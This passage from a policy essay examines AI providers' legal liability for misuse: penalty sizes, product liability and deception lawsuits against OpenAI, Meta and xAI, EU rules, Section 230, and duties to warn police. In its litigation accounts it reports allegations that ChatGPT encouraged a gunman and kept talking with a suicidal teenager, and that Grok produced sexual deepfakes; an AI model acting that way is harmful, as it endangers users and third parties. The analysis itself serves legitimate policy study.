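| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1–3 million per violation |

The American penalties are tiny compared with the money involved. California would have to prove about 1,700 violations of SB 53, each at the maximum penalty, to match the at least $1.7 billion that Anthropic earned in nine months from customers who broke its rules. Weak enforcement of a usage policy wouldn't count as a violation.

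A cap also means that further violations cost a company nothing once it expects to pay the maximum. Taiwan avoided this by setting its fine per scam ad. Minnesota similarly fines companies $500,000 for each violation of its ban on AI apps and websites that let people generate non-consensual sexual images, which took effect on 1 August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). A hundred proven violations could cost a company $50 million.

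### Suing over a harmful product

Private lawsuits don't depend on a regulator's willingness to act. Most of those against AI providers combine a product liability claim with a negligence claim. For product liability, the plaintiff argues that the chatbot was defective, and often doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. For negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions.

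*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself in 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that her lawyers presented the chatbot as a defectively designed product rather than a channel for harmful speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and it doesn't bind other judges.

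*Raine v. OpenAI* is now the leading case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025. His parents argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing safeguards.

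OpenAI's defence makes enforcement relevant to a product liability case, because a provider that blames a user for breaking its rules can be asked what it did when it saw the violation. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that the conversations continued anyway. If a jury accepts this, the usage policy may help the Raines more than OpenAI.

The lawsuits against OpenAI are not close to a verdict. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026, and Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*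 (2026) says the litigation could last for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that the families were still fighting over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Most of these plaintiffs are users or their relatives, so their cases are an imperfect guide to harm to people who don't use the product. A closer example is a federal lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the judge to stop the case because a similar one was pending in state court. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the judge refused but didn't decide whether OpenAI was responsible for the deaths.

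The women suing xAI over sexual deepfakes are also outsiders. They have an advantage over scam victims because Grok's account posted many such images publicly, which left no doubt about which model had made them. In September 2026 a federal judge in California declined to pause their proposed class action or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another proposed class action, filed in August, alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create sexual images of children and then trains the model on them (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). No court has ruled on that allegation.

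### Suing over broken promises

A state can sometimes avoid having to trace each injury by suing for deception. It then has to show that a company misled the public about safety, not that a particular violation harmed a particular person. Penalties usually apply to each misleading act or affected consumer, so they can add up quickly.

New Mexico used this approach against Meta. In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The total corresponds to 75,000 violations at the legal maximum of $5,000 each. It is still less than Meta's average daily revenue in 2024. But New Mexico has only about 2 million people, and similar verdicts in many states could add up to a much larger sum.

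Florida is trying something similar with a ten-count consumer protection suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026. The suit also seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable (Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026)). Personal liability could matter more than the amount of money suggests, because an executive may care little about a fine that shareholders pay.

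The case is at an early stage. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request is part of the original case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The injunction would go well beyond correcting misleading claims, so a judge could reject it and still find that OpenAI deceived consumers.

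A company can avoid deception claims by promising less. Suppose a provider enforces its rule against harassment poorly and expects to pay $2 million a year in penalties for misleading people about it. Proper enforcement would cost $3 million, while deleting the rule would cost $500,000 in lost business. The provider will delete the rule, and victims of harassment will be no better off. A provider could also promise less, and do so less conspicuously, by replacing "we ban accounts that harass others" with "we may take action".

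Providers can't always escape liability by promising less. Business customers may insist on firm rules, and consumer protection laws usually prohibit unfair practices as well as misleading statements. Deleting a rule on fraud would also attract a lot of attention. The incentive to promise less is strongest for rules that go beyond what the law requires, since those are the easiest to drop.

### New European rules

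Revised EU product liability rules will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person, whether or not they are a customer, has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

The rules also address the difficulty of proving what happened inside a complex system. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These provisions raise the chance of liability without changing the size of the award.

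The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to some property and data. They don't cover purely financial losses, so someone who sends money to a scammer probably can't use them to sue the provider whose model wrote the messages. It is also unclear whether a court would call a product defective because the company failed to ban a dangerous user, since a slow review team fits the idea of a defect less well than a model that helps plan an attack.

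The EU has dealt with sexual deepfakes more directly, by adding a ban on AI "nudification" tools to the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that break the Act's bans face its highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. A provider can't avoid the ban by deleting a rule from its usage policy, so the ban is a useful complement to deception claims.

Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another law when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously against Grok. The deterrence condition partly supports this objection. Raising the maximum fine from 6% to 7% of turnover increases it by a sixth, while raising the chance of a fine from 10% to 20% would double the expected fine. But a specific ban may also make a fine more likely, because the Commission won't have to argue about whether a company assessed its risks properly.

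### Section 230 and AI output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act limits American lawsuits but not the European rules. Under this 1996 law, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent Facebook post therefore usually can't hold Meta liable for publishing it.

Congress was reacting to two court decisions that together made moderation legally risky. In 1991 a federal court found CompuServe, an early online service, not liable for a defamatory publication that it hadn't reviewed and knew nothing about. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, a rival that screened its message boards, as a publisher that could be held liable for users' posts. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not reviewing content. Section 230 removed that incentive and protected services that remove objectionable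 material in good faith.

It is uncertain whether the law protects a chatbot's answers. It covers only information from another "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a user asks for a scam letter, the model writes it. The chatbot's provider can argue that the user is the real author, or that the model only rearranges what other people wrote. The victim can reply that the provider built the system that composed every sentence.

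Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI output, though experts doubted that it would fully shield AI that causes serious harm. Providers have had reason to avoid a ruling. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company could have invoked Section 230 but won on ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that OpenAI saw no point in risking a bad precedent.

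Several decisions in 2026 went against technology companies. A March ruling by a federal court in California could remove Section 230 protection for adverts made with a platform's own generative AI tools, if other courts follow it (Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026)). Two lawyers who reviewed the recent cases found courts increasingly reluctant to dismiss claims early on Section 230 grounds (Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026)).

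In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. In Techdirt's *section 230*, Mike Masnick argues that this destroys the law's main benefit, which was to end weak cases before they became expensive. The effect on deterrence is mixed, because providers now face higher legal costs even in cases they would win. This gives them a reason to prevent harm, but also to ban blameless users who might attract a lawsuit.

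Section 230 can still defeat a deception claim. In September a federal judge in California ruled that it barred a proposed class action accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while carrying cryptocurrency scam apps. The judge dismissed the claims but let the plaintiffs revise them (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Outside developers made the apps, so the decision offers little guidance on text generated by a company's own model.

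Techdirt's *liability* reports that the Regional Court of Munich treated Google's AI-written search summaries as the company's own content and temporarily barred it from repeating false claims about two publishers. American courts may eventually agree, but a provider could be fully responsible for its model's answers and still have no duty to find and ban the person who asked for them.

### Tumbler Ridge and what a provider must do once it knows

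The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge killings test whether such a duty exists. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account without telling the police, and by November 2026 it faced 41 lawsuits from families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account considered the user a credible threat (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

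American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from a third person's crime. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on an exception. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court ruled that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for some users, including the shooter.

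OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That answers the narrow legal point, but not the reason for the exception, which is that someone in a position to learn of a danger may be the only person able to prevent it. The comparison is still imperfect, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, whereas OpenAI's reviewers saw only text. California's current rule also requires an identifiable victim. It isn't public whether the shooter named one, and OpenAI is asking the court to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed.

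OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. That argument applies better to claims about what ChatGPT said than to the claim that the company's staff should have called the police.

The parties also disagree about where the cases should be heard. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI considers British Columbia the better place because the witnesses, records and affected institutions are there. The individual plaintiffs answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They add that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some families' compensation to little more than funeral costs. If they are right, moving the cases would greatly reduce the penalty for the same conduct.

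A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It can't say that as easily about Tumbler Ridge, because its own detection system raised an alarm. A provider with no detection system could more easily plead ignorance in both cases.

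The incentive not to look for violators can be large. Suppose one in 10,000 violators a provider finds and bans later attacks someone, and a court then awards $5 million because the provider knew of the danger and told nobody. That adds an expected cost of $500 for each violator found. Finding and banning a violator used to save the provider $150, but now it loses $350 each time, so it does better by not looking.

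Even when a provider learned of a danger can be disputed. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first heard of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. A judge ordered the account to stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If providers become liable only once they know of a danger, they also have a reason to make it hard for outsiders to submit warnings.

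### The privacy case against wider referral

A provider that fears lawsuits like these could report far more users to the police. Suppose reporting an innocent person costs the provider $50 and failing to report a future attacker costs it $5 million. It would then save money, on average, by reporting anyone with more than a one in 100,000 chance of attacking someone. If it also had to count $5,000 of harm to each innocent person it reported, the threshold would rise to about one in 1,000.

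Attacks are so rare that even careful reviewers would report mostly harmless people. If 100,000 users discuss violence and 10 of them will attack someone, reviewers who catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly report 1% of the others will send the police about 1,008 names. Only 8 of those people are dangerous, and the police may not be able to tell which.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping referral narrow. It cites a woman in Florida who wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her in September 2026 for making written threats. Police may have prevented an attack, or they may have arrested someone who only typed an angry message to a machine. People who expect such consequences may also stop confiding dangerous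 thoughts, including to services that could steer them towards help.

Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria, drawn partly from the rules for therapists and email providers. A referral should always involve a serious danger to life or physical safety, rest on facts in the conversation and follow human review. The danger should normally be imminent and have an identifiable target. They would allow an exception when the user has the means, has made concrete preparations and could realistically carry out the attack, even if no date or victim is known. Without that exception, a provider might have to ignore someone who has bought a weapon but not yet chosen a day.

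Under these criteria, a threat to property alone would not justify telling the police. A provider could still ban a scammer, because closing an account doesn't disclose a private conversation to the state.

The researchers also compared 27 public documents from six American providers. Only OpenAI limited referral to imminent risks to people and said that humans make the decision. In its current notice, OpenAI also says it may refer a case even when the user has not stated a target, method or time. Anthropic's documents allow disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property. None of the six providers published the specific facts that decide a referral or said whether they tell users afterwards.

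Three of the researchers judged the documents themselves and agreed unanimously on 41 of 48 points, so some of the classifications are debatable. They also acknowledge that their starting point, that AI conversations should be private unless there is a strong reason otherwise, is a moral choice. A bereaved family might weigh privacy differently. US law permits providers to disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require them to, so the decision is left to each provider.

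### Rules that don't reward ignorance

Lawmakers can reduce these perverse incentives by changing what triggers liability. The table compares four possibilities.

| What makes the provider liable | It never looked | It found the violator and responded reasonably | It found the violator and did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the violation | Not liable | May be liable if harm still follows | Liable |
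| Knowledge, with protection for good-faith enforcement | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Failure to monitor and respond reasonably | Liable if looking was affordable | Not liable | Liable |
| Any harm from a violation | Liable | Liable if harm still follows | Liable |

Making the provider pay for any harm gives it the strongest reason to prevent violations. But the provider would also pay for crimes it could not have stopped, and might withdraw useful services or ban users on thin evidence. This approach also fails when victims can't trace the harm.

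A duty of reasonable monitoring matches the definition of under-enforcement most closely. American courts sometimes judge negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. The better classifier in the earlier example cost $400,000 a year and was worth $835,000 once outside harm was counted, so a provider that rejected it could be negligent. The provider could not defend itself by saying it never saw the violations, because the classifier would have found them.

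Such a duty could push providers to read more private conversations. Partly for this reason, the DSA forbids governments from imposing a general monitoring obligation on the online services it covers. A narrower duty could require providers to respond promptly to outside warnings, check a random sample of use and run automated checks for the most serious harms. A provider that offered zero data retention would have to show that it had considered safeguards that work without storing content.

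Another option is to hold companies liable when they fail to act on outside warnings. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on payment rules that would make an online platform liable to banks for fraud losses if it had been told about fraudulent content and left it up. A platform can't avoid that liability by switching off its own detection. The method suits public adverts better than chatbots, though, because outsiders can't report conversations they haven't seen.

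Regulators can also reduce penalties for companies that report their own failures. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find violations through systematic checks, report them quickly and fix them. It can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules, so reporting a violation doesn't make it profitable.

A penalty discount for self-reporting has to be large when outsiders are unlikely to discover the failure. If a provider has a 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty, staying silent costs it $100 on average. It won't report itself if doing so means a certain penalty of $5,000, and even a 98% discount would leave it $100 worse off than silence. If regular audits raised the chance of discovery to 60%, silence would cost $6,000 on average, and the provider would be better off reporting the failure and paying $5,000. Discounts for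 self-reporting therefore work best alongside independent audits.

Protection for good-faith enforcement covers providers that look for misuse, find something and make an honest mistake. Section 230 already protects services that remove material in good faith, and under the DSA a service doesn't lose its legal protection merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content. A similar rule for AI providers could establish that flagging or banning an account doesn't by itself prove that the provider should have called the police. It could also limit damages for a wrongful ban if the user had a quick and genuine way to appeal.

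This protection alone would still let a provider escape liability by never looking for violations, so it needs to be paired with a duty to monitor. It also needs conditions, or a provider could run a superficial detection system and claim to have acted in good faith. To qualify, a provider might have to record why it acted or didn't, apply the same threshold to large and small customers, and keep those records for an auditor. It would lose the protection if the records showed that managers had overruled a reviewer to keep a customer's revenue.
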